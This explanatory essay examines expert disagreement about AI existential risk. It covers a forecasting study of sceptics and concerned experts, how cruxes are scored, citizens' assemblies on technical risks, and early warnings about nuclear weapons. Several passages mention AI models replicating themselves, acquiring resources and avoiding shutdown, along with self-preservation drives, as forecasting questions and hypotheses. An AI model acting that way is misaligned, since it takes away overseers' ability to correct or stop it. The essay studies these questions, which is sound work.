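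In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion did not materially change the forecasts of either AI specialists or superforecasters. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, which the organisers defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%.

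Critics explained the result by noting that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had a dozen other subjects to consider, and that some of the specialists may not have been the best people to make the case. A smaller study with better-chosen people and more time might have had a different outcome.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute ran that study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it at length, and they also published an article on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), in the journal *Risk Analysis*. They chose eleven sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, nine of them superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of eleven people, AI safety researchers and others who were well informed, whom the organisers expected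 to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that paid for the study, recommended some of this group.

The sceptics read essays making the case for concern and could question outside specialists. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. In most of these calls a moderator asked them to summarise each other's views and then suggest tests. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned group worked a median of 31.

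Both groups estimated the chance of an "existential catastrophe" from AI by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover, such as a population that stays below one million for a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even that small convergence had little to do with the discussions. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments or the public had responded to AI that spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Only one cited something like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one raised a figure to correct a typing error.

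Ignorance of each other's case does not seem to explain this, since each group could list most of the other's main arguments in a survey at the end. But a reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case omitted that group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own first argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Each group was therefore asking the other to explain why an unlikely chain of events would happen.

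Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, doubted that more time would have helped. In an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*), he said he saw no evidence that people who had barely changed their views in 50 to 100 hours would have agreed after 1,000. His doubt is fair, although nobody has tried 1,000 hours.

### Measuring what a crux is worth

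The participants' main job was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change what one or both groups believed about the risk. A useful crux had to be answerable by about 2030. The participants and organisers came up with around 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into short forecasting questions, and people spent about ten minutes on each. They spent roughly an hour on each of four other questions, some of which were fuller versions of the short ones.

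A crux can look important and be nearly worthless, because the event may be too unlikely or may not change anybody's mind. The organisers therefore measured how far a person should expect to move once the answer is known. Write C for the event in the crux and r for the person's present estimate of the risk. The estimate becomes r₁ if C happens and r₀ if it doesn't. The value of the crux is then

P(C) × D(r₁, r) + P(not C) × D(r₀, r)

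where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures the distance between two probabilities. Logarithms make a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than the same rise from 15.0% to 15.1%.

In one of the study's illustrations, Alice puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of the risk would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it did not. Resolving this crux would give Alice about 2% of what she would gain from learning for certain whether AI causes a catastrophe, which is a good score by the study's standards. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the study's public data page, also lists a sceptic called Eve, who put the risk at 3% whether or not AI took part in severe cyberattacks, so resolving that question would be worth nothing to her.

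A second measure, for pairs of opponents, adds the distances between their estimates in both directions, D(a, b) + D(b, a), and subtracts the distance they should expect once they know the answer. Opponents usually disagree about how likely the event is, so the organisers used the geometric mean of their odds. A positive score means the answer should bring the two closer together, and a negative score means it should move them further apart.

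### The best crux

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether evaluators would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to replicate on their own, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. The finding would have to come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group. The median concerned participant thought such a finding 25% likely, and the median sceptic 1%.

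Rosenberg and colleagues give the estimates of Blake and Yael (both aliases), whose score was the median among all 121 possible pairs. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and would hardly change that estimate whether or not METR found these abilities. Yael put the risk at 22.9% and would raise it to 30.5% if METR found them or lower it to 19.4% if it did not. The gap between the two would therefore grow from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, or shrink to about 19. Blake thought the finding was 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, for a combined estimate of about 22%.

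The answer to the best question that 22 people could find in two months should remove 5.35% of their disagreement, measured on the study's logarithmic scale. The report converts this to 1.22 percentage points, though a plain average of the two possible gaps gives a reduction of about 1.0, so the gap should close by about a twentieth either way.

An invented example with rounder numbers shows how such a crux works. A sceptic thinks the event has a 10% chance of happening, and a concerned person thinks it has a 50% chance. They estimate the risk as follows.

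| | Sceptic | Concerned person | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.118% | 20% | 19.9 | 169 to 1 |
| If the event happens | 1% | 30% | 29.0 | 30 to 1 |
| If it does not | 0.02% | 10% | 10.0 | 500 to 1 |

The first row follows from the other two. The sceptic's present estimate, for instance, is 10% of 1% plus 90% of 0.02%. The gap widens by nine points if the event happens and narrows by ten if it does not. The combined chance of the event is 25%, so the expected gap is 14.7 points. By the study's measure, this crux would remove about 30% of the disagreement, several times as much as the real crux.

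In the example, both people always move in the same direction, so they do not meet in the middle. The gap between their estimates narrows mainly because the event does not happen and the concerned person becomes less worried. The real crux worked in much the same way. The ratio between the estimates moves in the opposite direction to the gap. If the event happens, the sceptic's estimate rises more than eightfold and the concerned person's by only half, so the ratio shrinks while the gap widens. People who say opponents "converge" should specify whether they mean the gap or the ratio.

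Probability theory limits how much we should expect any crux to narrow a disagreement. A consistent forecaster's present estimate is the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also see more than a 10% chance of soon putting it at 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes the full 0.1% to that average. And if one likely event could bring two people to agree, their estimates would probably be closer already. The study's modest result is therefore weaker evidence of stubbornness than it looks.

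### What has happened since

The crux is still unresolved. Its deadline is the end of 2030, and METR and similar groups do not appear to have published a finding that any model has all three abilities. In August 2025, METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 was very unlikely to be able to replicate and survive on its own.

If a tester did announce such a finding, people might well argue about whether it counted, because a loosely worded crux allows each side to accept a result in principle and reject it when it arrives. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that "avoiding deactivation" could mean renting computers from several cloud companies and restarting copies as they fail, or breaking into secure private data centres, which is far harder. A concerned participant made a similar complaint during the study. One of the sceptics added that a model might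 have the three abilities "in a very weak" form.

Most of the study's other questions also run until 2030, so nobody can yet score the 22 participants properly. The institute did score the larger tournament's short-range forecasts in September 2025, and both sides had badly underestimated AI progress. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a reference page, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on the tournament's benchmarks, while specialists had given about 25%. AI first performed at gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had expected this in 2035 and specialists in 2030.

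There is little evidence for trusting the specialists more about extinction as well. Across all the questions the institute could score, on AI and other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and it found no clear link between a person's accuracy and their view of the long-run risk. Progress on benchmarks also explained little of the 2023 disagreement. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030 and the concerned group gave it 10%, but neither group expected to become much more worried if AI succeeded.

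### Where the groups agreed

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The concerned group gave a median chance of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population, or make people's lives much worse on average. The sceptics also gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%.

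The two groups expected the bad outcomes at very different times. The concerned group put a 35% chance on one of them occurring before 2100 and only a few per cent on the nine centuries after that. The sceptics gave 7.6% before 2100, 12% for the following century and 20% for the rest of the millennium. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, though three of them answered "never".

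Some of this agreement comes from the broader question, since misery is a much easier condition to meet than extinction. A forecast for the year 3000 also has little predictive value. But it is useful to know that most of the sceptics did not think advanced AI was impossible or harmless. They thought it would take longer to become powerful in the physical world, that some important tasks would still need humans, and that killing everybody is very difficult. The median sceptic put a 1% chance on AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 32% for the concerned group. One sceptic remarked, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

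This is probably the study's most useful result for a government. If a precaution would be worth its cost at 1%, an official does not need the two groups to agree on a number. The disagreement matters for measures so expensive that only the higher estimate could justify them.

### Why they did not agree

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagreed mainly about the long run and about how to reason in general. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that many species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps, while the sceptics wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated.

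Trust was another obstacle. For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named researchers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic would not move. This question scored about minus 10% on the study's measure, so the answer should push the groups further apart. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem, if accepted by experts the concerned group chose, would also lower that group's estimate, to 2%, and leave the sceptics' unchanged.

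Even when participants trusted the evidence, they did not always agree on what it would mean. The organisers asked how a year of more than 15% world economic growth before 2070 would affect the likelihood of catastrophe. Ten participants thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful, others as a sign that humans had learned to control it, so even a venue that correctly determined whether the growth would happen would not have settled their disagreement about catastrophe.

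One reader who commented on the institute's summary suggested that the concerned group relied on theory because anyone who expects a break with the past has to argue against the historical record. A second reader thought this was probably right, but replied that an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is unlikely to be strong enough to overcome the poor record of long, complicated predictions. Both points have some force, but the sceptics' records come from questions that were mostly resolved within a year or two, and nobody knows how well that skill applies to events eighty years away.

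Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, tended to think that humans could always switch it off, and considered the catastrophic risks overstated. The other saw future AI as an agent that would develop its own drives, such as self-preservation. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. The respondents who were least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas.

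Severin Field infers that better explanation of the basic concepts would help. That is reasonable for people who don't know the concepts, but the 2023 study suggests that it would not help much. The sceptics in that study had read the arguments and could repeat most of them, but still put the risk at about one in a thousand. People who are already worried also have more reason to learn the vocabulary, so worry may lead to familiarity with the concepts rather than the other way round. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and around ten of those were safety researchers.

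*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts arguments about AI on a popular podcast more finely, into definitions, facts, causes and moral judgments. It traces the disagreement over extinction mainly to beliefs about causes, specifically whether people can design a complex system to behave as they want or must expect unplanned behaviour to emerge from it. This fits the two clusters in the survey quite well. It also suggests that the experts do not mainly disagree about values, so the dispute looks more suitable for research than the one over nuclear power was.

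### When no experiment can decide

The psychologists' protocol assumes that the opponents can run a test. In July 2026, McQueen and Müller, who work in philosophy and the foundations of physics, published a template for disputes in which the opponents can't. One participant advocates a theory and the other criticizes it, with a neutral mediator if they want one.

The advocate and the critic of a theory begin by identifying its weakest points and agreeing on what kind of argument should change their minds. The critic then builds the strongest version of the theory in their own words, under the advocate's supervision, and practises defending it. Next, the critic develops objections, which the advocate checks for misunderstandings and tries to answer using ideas already in the theory. They repeat this until either the critic accepts that the theory survives because of a new and non-obvious argument,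 or the advocate accepts that it needs revision.

McQueen and Müller tried the procedure on each other. In one project, Müller pressed McQueen on a proposal that consciousness plays a part in quantum physics. With a third physicist as mediator, they found that even a very simple version needed a surprising number of extra terms in its equations. They swapped roles in *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026). McQueen, who believes in an external physical world, had to make the case for Müller's theory that reality consists fundamentally of first-person states before he could attack it. They left readers to decide whether the theory had met his objections.

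The 2023 study required much less of its participants. A sceptic had to summarise the argument for instrumental convergence but did not have to defend it against other sceptics, and no concerned participant had to defend the claim that societies usually adapt in time. Researchers could apply the template to either argument without waiting for 2030. The template would work better for these arguments than for the overall probability of catastrophe, which depends on too many separate judgments for one advocate to defend.

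Its standard of success is also far easier to meet than agreement. A concession on one objection is enough, and the two participants decide for themselves whether they have met the standard. McQueen and Müller say a collaboration should lead to a publication only when it succeeds. If others follow that rule, failed collaborations will go unrecorded, as most already do in psychology.

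## Can a citizens' assembly judge a technical risk?

When experts can't persuade each other, a government can ask people who have taken no side. In a citizens' assembly, members of the public chosen by lot decide what to recommend, and the experts appear only as witnesses. Lay panels have mostly decided what precautions to recommend against an uncertain danger. They have rarely tried to rule on a disputed fact, which lessens the worry that amateurs will get the science wrong.

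### How an assembly works

Organisers usually write to thousands of randomly chosen households, then select from the volunteers a group that matches the population in age, sex, education, region and sometimes opinion. The matching matters because few people reply. In 2019 the organisers of Britain's climate assembly wrote to 30,000 households, and about 6% replied. They set quotas for how worried people were about climate change, so that the 108 members would not all be very worried about it. But quotas can't correct for traits that nobody measures, such as willingness to attend long meetings.

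The members get briefing papers, which advisers from different sides of the dispute should have checked for balance. Over several weekends they question experts and campaigners. They discuss the answers in small groups with a trained facilitator, who makes sure quiet people speak. They then write recommendations and vote on them, and the authority that commissioned the assembly publishes a response. A version with one or two dozen members is usually called a citizens' jury or consensus conference.

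A poll measures opinions that people already have, often on a subject they have barely considered, so the wording can matter a lot. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from that year. Each pollster asked a different question, and the share of American adults who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. People with strong views are the most likely to turn up to an open consultation. An assembly is supposed to show what a cross-section of the public would think after studying the matter.

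### The Cambridge review board

The lay panel that came closest to judging a technical risk sat in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Molecular biologists had already agreed on precautions, and that June the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the work. But several Harvard biologists thought the laboratory unsafe, and a local weekly put their objections on its cover. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, describes how Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years, made the matter one of public health. Vellucci asked why anyone should do such experiments in one of the most densely populated cities in the country.

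In July the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the experiments that the NIH considered more dangerous, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and decided to appoint a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had advised him to mix supporters and opponents with a few neutral citizens, but he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of biologists. He rejected that too, because scientists were the ones who disagreed, and he doubted he could find any who knew the subject and had no preconceived view. Critics of the science court made the same objection to its judges that year.

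Sullivan picked residents from different parts of the city, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun, a former mayor, a specialist in infectious diseases and Sheldon Krimsky, who criticised the academies' report on engineered crops four decades later. Because Sullivan chose the members himself, the board was not a citizens' assembly in the strict sense. The nurse and the infectious disease specialist also gave it some medical knowledge.

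*A Controversy On Tape* reports that the nine members cross-examined experts for and against the research over five months. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and then deliberated for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The council extended the moratorium while the members worked. In January 1977 they unanimously advised the city to allow the research under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. For example, the city's rules required that laboratory technicians sit on the universities' safety committees and that workers receive specific safety training, according to the National Library of Medicine. In February Vellucci proposed a complete ban instead. When that failed, he joined the other eight council members in voting for the board's plan, Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

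The board did well on all four tests. The feared epidemics have not happened in the decades since. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who had been a leading opponent of the research, told The Harvard Crimson that the board's members had "exercised sober judgement". The council acted within weeks, and it had stopped the work in question until it had an answer, a condition that Minnesota's farmers had asked for but did not get.

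However, Cambridge's question was easy for a lay panel. Its members only had to say which precautions would satisfy the city, not estimate how likely an accident was, and the extra precautions were cheap enough for the universities to accept. The members also took their idea of the danger from the city. The geneticist George Church, who worked with the technique at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that nearly all the discussion was about accidental release and that people "completely ignored" deliberate misuse.

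Neither side had predicted that the rules would appeal to industry. Scheffler found that biotechnology companies came to prefer towns with regulations, because a firm building a factory wanted to know what its neighbours would tolerate. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had passed their own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. The rules did not reassure people permanently, though. In 1982 a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, which revived an old fear, and city officials put pointed questions to the company's president.

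### Denmark's consensus conferences

Denmark made lay panels a regular part of government. Its consensus conferences took their name from the NIH's medical conferences, but their panels consisted of about fifteen members of the public instead of doctors. The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had created to advise it, recruited them by newspaper advertisement and later by letters to random addresses. The panel spent two weekends learning about the subject, writing its questions and helping to choose the experts who would answer them. It then questioned the experts in public for a day or two and wrote a report, in which the experts could correct only factual mistakes.

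The first conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and farming. Afterwards, parliament left genetically engineered animals out of the national biotechnology research programme. In 1989, a panel considered food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill germs and insects. The panel advised against irradiating any food except dried spices, and parliament broadly agreed.

An international expert committee had concluded in 1980 that irradiating any food up to a specified dose was safe, and later reviews have supported that conclusion. The Danish panel may still have been right, because people can reasonably refuse a harmless process they see no need for. But a minister would have learned more from the committee about whether irradiated food was dangerous, and more from the panel about what the public would accept. The European Union's common list of foods for irradiation, agreed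 in 1999, included only dried herbs, spices and seasonings.

### Britain's two answers on GM crops

In 2003 the British government paid for a national debate, "GM Nation?", on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops. The organisers held open meetings and also recruited groups of people to study the subject, so the two methods can be compared directly.

Over six weeks that summer, people attended more than 600 local meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires. Just over half of the respondents never wanted to see the crops grown in Britain. The organisers also recruited 77 people with no particular involvement in the issue and divided them into ten groups. Each group met twice, with two weeks in between for its members to find out more. At first they were much less hostile than the people at the open meetings. By the end they were more willing to believe in some benefits,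 especially for medicine and poor countries, but also more worried about the risks.

The organisers concluded that attitudes harden as people learn more. Nick Pidgeon and other researchers who evaluated the debate thought it had exaggerated outright opposition. In their own survey that summer, 36% of the public opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. Both conclusions can be right. The open meetings were a poor guide to what the public thought, but they may have been a better guide to how uncommitted people's views would change. The evidence for that change comes from only 77 people, with no comparison group, so nobody can be sure.

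In March 2004 ministers announced that they would decide crop by crop. They turned down beet and oilseed rape because large field trials had found that growing them reduced the weeds and insects that wildlife depends on. They approved one type of maize with conditions, and its manufacturer withdrew it within weeks. Opponents got most of what they wanted, but mainly because of the trials. The trial results appeared after the public debate had ended, so the public had debated the risks without the best evidence on one of them.

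### France's climate convention

President Emmanuel Macron gave an assembly a much larger task after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. He asked 150 people chosen by lot how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020, questioned experts, and worked with lawyers who helped turn their ideas into draft laws. They produced 149 proposals, which Macron had promised to pass "unfiltered" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations.

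President Macron immediately rejected three of the proposals from France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends. The government said it had taken up more than 100 at least in part. The environmental news site Reporterre counted about 10% adopted intact by the spring of 2021, 37% weakened and 53% rejected. The counts differ because a proposal could be adopted in a much weaker form. The members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours, for instance, but the law set the limit at two and a half. When the members met again in February 2021 to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

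The convention is weak evidence on whether citizens can judge a technical risk, since Macron took the science of climate change for granted in the question he put to it. It is more useful for studying how governments respond to an assembly's proposals. The Cambridge board gave its council a single plan to accept or refuse, whereas the convention made 149 proposals, so the French government could adopt the convenient ones and still claim to have listened.

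### What deliberation does to knowledge and opinion

Assemblies change people's minds. The best-known experiment is America in One Room, which the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues ran in 2019. They brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for four days of balanced briefings, moderated discussion and questions to experts, and surveyed a control group that stayed at home. Participants moved towards the centre on most of the issues that had divided the parties. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%.

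Discussion without these safeguards can have the opposite effect. In an experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie divided about sixty people from a liberal town and a conservative town into groups, without mixing the towns, and gave them no balanced briefing. After discussing a climate treaty and two other subjects, the groups held more extreme views and their members agreed with one another more.

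It is less clear which part of an assembly informs participants and changes their minds. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer followed a twelve-person jury in Australia that considered the future of a road through a rainforest. Most of the change in opinion came while the jurors were visiting the site, reading and hearing witnesses, before they formally deliberated. Discussion seemed to matter more in a larger American trial on medical evidence. Kristin Carman and her colleagues randomly assigned well over a thousand people either to one of several kinds of group deliberation or to a group that only read the materials. The people who deliberated learned more, and their attitudes shifted.

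If assembly members' conclusions depend heavily on the information they receive, the people who write the briefing have great influence over the result. This is the most serious objection to assemblies. The usual safeguard is to have people on opposing sides approve the briefing together. The Danish and Cambridge panels had a stronger one, because they could ask their own questions and call for more evidence. Some proposals for AI lack even the usual safeguard. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* contains a plan for a council of 100 Americans that would help choose the principles AI systems follow. Experts from government and industry would compile its training materials. Critics of the AI companies would have good reason to distrust the council's conclusions, even if they were sensible.

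Another objection is that assemblies are too small. Treated as a poll, a panel of 15 has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, and even a panel of 150 has one of about 8. A narrow majority on a small panel is therefore almost useless as a measure of public opinion, but wider agreement can be informative. In 2019, two British juries of 18 people each, in different cities, heard the same evidence about whether AI systems should have to explain their decisions. Both put accuracy first in medicine and cared more about explanations in hiring and criminal justice. This suggests that the answers didn't depend much on which 18 people sat, though different witnesses might have led to different answers.

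The complaint that governments use only the results they like is plainly true of France. Commissions and academies have the same problem, and the remedy for all of them is to get a commitment in advance. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, which has had a permanent system of assemblies since 2019, parliament has to debate the recommendations. It can still reject them, but it must publicly justify doing so.

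### Assemblies on AI

Citizens have deliberated about AI several times, but no assembly chosen by lot appears to have been asked to judge whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University had about 1,500 people in four countries discuss how chatbots should behave. In 2024 the Belgian government asked 60 people chosen by lot for their views on AI in the European Union. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* describes Canadian assemblies that called for a digital regulator and more transparency about decisions made by algorithms.

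For California's latest public consultation, the governor's office invited every resident in May 2026 to describe how AI was affecting their work and the economy, and to suggest what the state should do (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). This was not an assembly chosen by lot, and its task was not to judge a technical risk either. The questionnaire closed on 2 July (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026), and the state then held small online discussions about the ideas it had received. More than 2,700 people took part in all (Engaged California, *What we heard*).

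Engaged California used a lottery but drew only from people who had expressed interest, according to the Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*. A citizens' assembly also depends on volunteers, but its organisers first write to a random sample, so somebody who never visits a government website is as likely to be invited as an activist. The programme was therefore an open consultation followed by discussion groups.

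Newsom announced the findings in October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three most popular themes. Participants wanted to hold AI companies responsible for harm they cause, to protect people and the environment from the effects of AI's resource use, and to have rules about where and how AI can be used safely. These are useful signs of what engaged Californians care about. They don't show how likely a loss of control is, which participants weren't asked to assess. The exercise has one advantage over many assemblies, because a May executive order directed state agencies to take account of its findings "to the extent practicable".

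### One evening at Harvard

An assembly on catastrophic risk would consist mostly of people new to the subject, so it matters how easily newcomers change their minds. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, followed by 13 minutes for the audience.

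Audience members chose a range, before and after the event, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The audience was already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%.

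| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers and the experts started with similar estimates, so the event created the gap between them. The newcomers also became more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, but a persuasive speaker would produce the same pattern. Only two of the ten experts changed their estimates, which Kestin and Soares rightly treat as weak evidence.

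The study has no control group, its audience chose to come, and the speaker and the moderator wrote it. Unlike an assembly, it also did not give opponents equal time. Still, people who know little about AI risk can apparently shift by ten points in an hour, whereas the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting study hardly changed their views in eight weeks. A government that wanted to rely on an assembly's verdict should therefore run several assemblies in parallel, with different witnesses, and see whether they agree.

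### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, want an assembly to do more than advise one government. In 2023 they first called for randomly chosen citizens to help govern AI, in a piece written with Andrew Sorota (*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*). After the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said in September 2026 that the industry should moderate its pace, Landemore and Tang replied in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that the companies could not simply agree to slow down, because each government fears that its rival will take the lead. They proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of the companies and national governments.

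Landemore and Tang base their argument on a game called the stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter leaves only from fear that somebody else will. In the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. Landemore and Tang think the AI race is a stag hunt, in which the stag is a pace slow enough to be safe and the hare is a temporary lead. If so, the players will slow down without being forced once each is assured that the others will too. That assurance takes verification and a witness they all believe.

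Whether the race is a stag hunt depends on how dangerous the players think it is. Suppose two countries each value a shared slowdown at 10 points. Racing alone is worth 12, racing together is worth 4, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If either country races, there is some chance of a catastrophe in which both lose 100 points and any gains. These numbers are invented, but they show how the game changes.

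| What a country and its rival do | Value if the risk is 0.1% | Value if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 10 | 10 |
| It races, the rival slows down | 11.9 | −10.4 |
| Both race | 3.9 | −16.8 |
| It slows down, the rival races | −0.1 | −20 |

At a risk of 20%, the country should slow down if its rival does and race if its rival races, which is a stag hunt. Slowing down is worthwhile even if there is only about a 14% chance that the rival will do the same. At a risk of 0.1%, the country should race whatever its rival does, so assurances would not change its choice. The situation becomes a stag hunt once the risk exceeds about 1.8%. The sceptics in the 2023 study put the risk well below that level and the concerned group put it well above, so on these numbers they would disagree about whether the two governments are in a stag hunt at all. An assembly could help governments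 that already believe in the danger to trust each other, but it would first have to persuade those that don't believe in it.

An assembly would also be poorly placed to check whether anyone was cheating. Landemore and Tang leave verification to outside evaluators working inside the companies, and point out that evaluators cannot reassure a rival government if the companies hire them and set their thresholds. Citizens could solve part of this problem by setting the thresholds and questioning the evaluators in public, but they could not tell for themselves whether a company had hidden a training run. The Cambridge board could ask two universities for their safety records because the city could shut the laboratories. An assembly independent of every government would have no such power. The American and Chinese governments would also each have to believe that the other had not influenced who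 was chosen for the assembly or what evidence its members saw.

There has been little experience with global assemblies. In 2021 organisers used a lottery based on a map of world population to recruit 100 people, who deliberated online for 68 hours and sent a declaration to the UN climate talks in Glasgow, with little visible effect on the negotiations. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, wrote that a permanent successor was being set up but would begin with climate. A coalition called the Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance, and in September 2026 it was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

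Time may be the biggest obstacle. Another essay by Landemore, Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, concedes that a worldwide, in-person process would be right if there were a few years to spare, and that there may not be. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* contains a more modest idea that better suits a short deadline. An assembly could meet before any emergency and decide what officials may do in one, so that officials can act quickly within limits the public has accepted. The members could specify, for instance, what evidence of danger would justify shutting down a system, much as the Cambridge board specified what precautions would justify opening a laboratory. Officials would still need someone else to tell them whether that evidence existed.

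## How were earlier warnings of catastrophe from new technology judged?

Since the 1940s, scientists have several times had to decide whether a new technology might kill an enormous number of people, or everyone. They were usually working on the technology themselves, because few others understood it well enough. Their answers have mostly held up so far. That is only weak evidence that they reasoned well, because if catastrophe was unlikely to begin with, even a careless judgment that the technology was safe would usually have held up.

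### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, one of a small group planning the atomic bomb, asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that fusion heated the surrounding air enough to fuse too, the reaction would spread around the planet. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, soon found reasons why this could not happen. Emil Konopinski, Teller and a third physicist later wrote up the calculation in detail. They found that air that hot would always radiate away more energy than fusion supplied. Even on assumptions chosen to favour ignition, the losses were at least about 1.6 times the gains, and the margin was that small only at temperatures no bomb then planned could reach.

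Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates their report to 1946, the year after the first bomb test, so those who went ahead with the test relied on earlier, less formal versions of the argument. They do not seem to have been worried. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would destroy the world, hours before it took place.

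These judges were building the bomb in secret and feared that Germany would get one first, and no outsider could check their work. But they would have died with everyone else if they had been wrong, so they had little reason to fool themselves about this particular risk.

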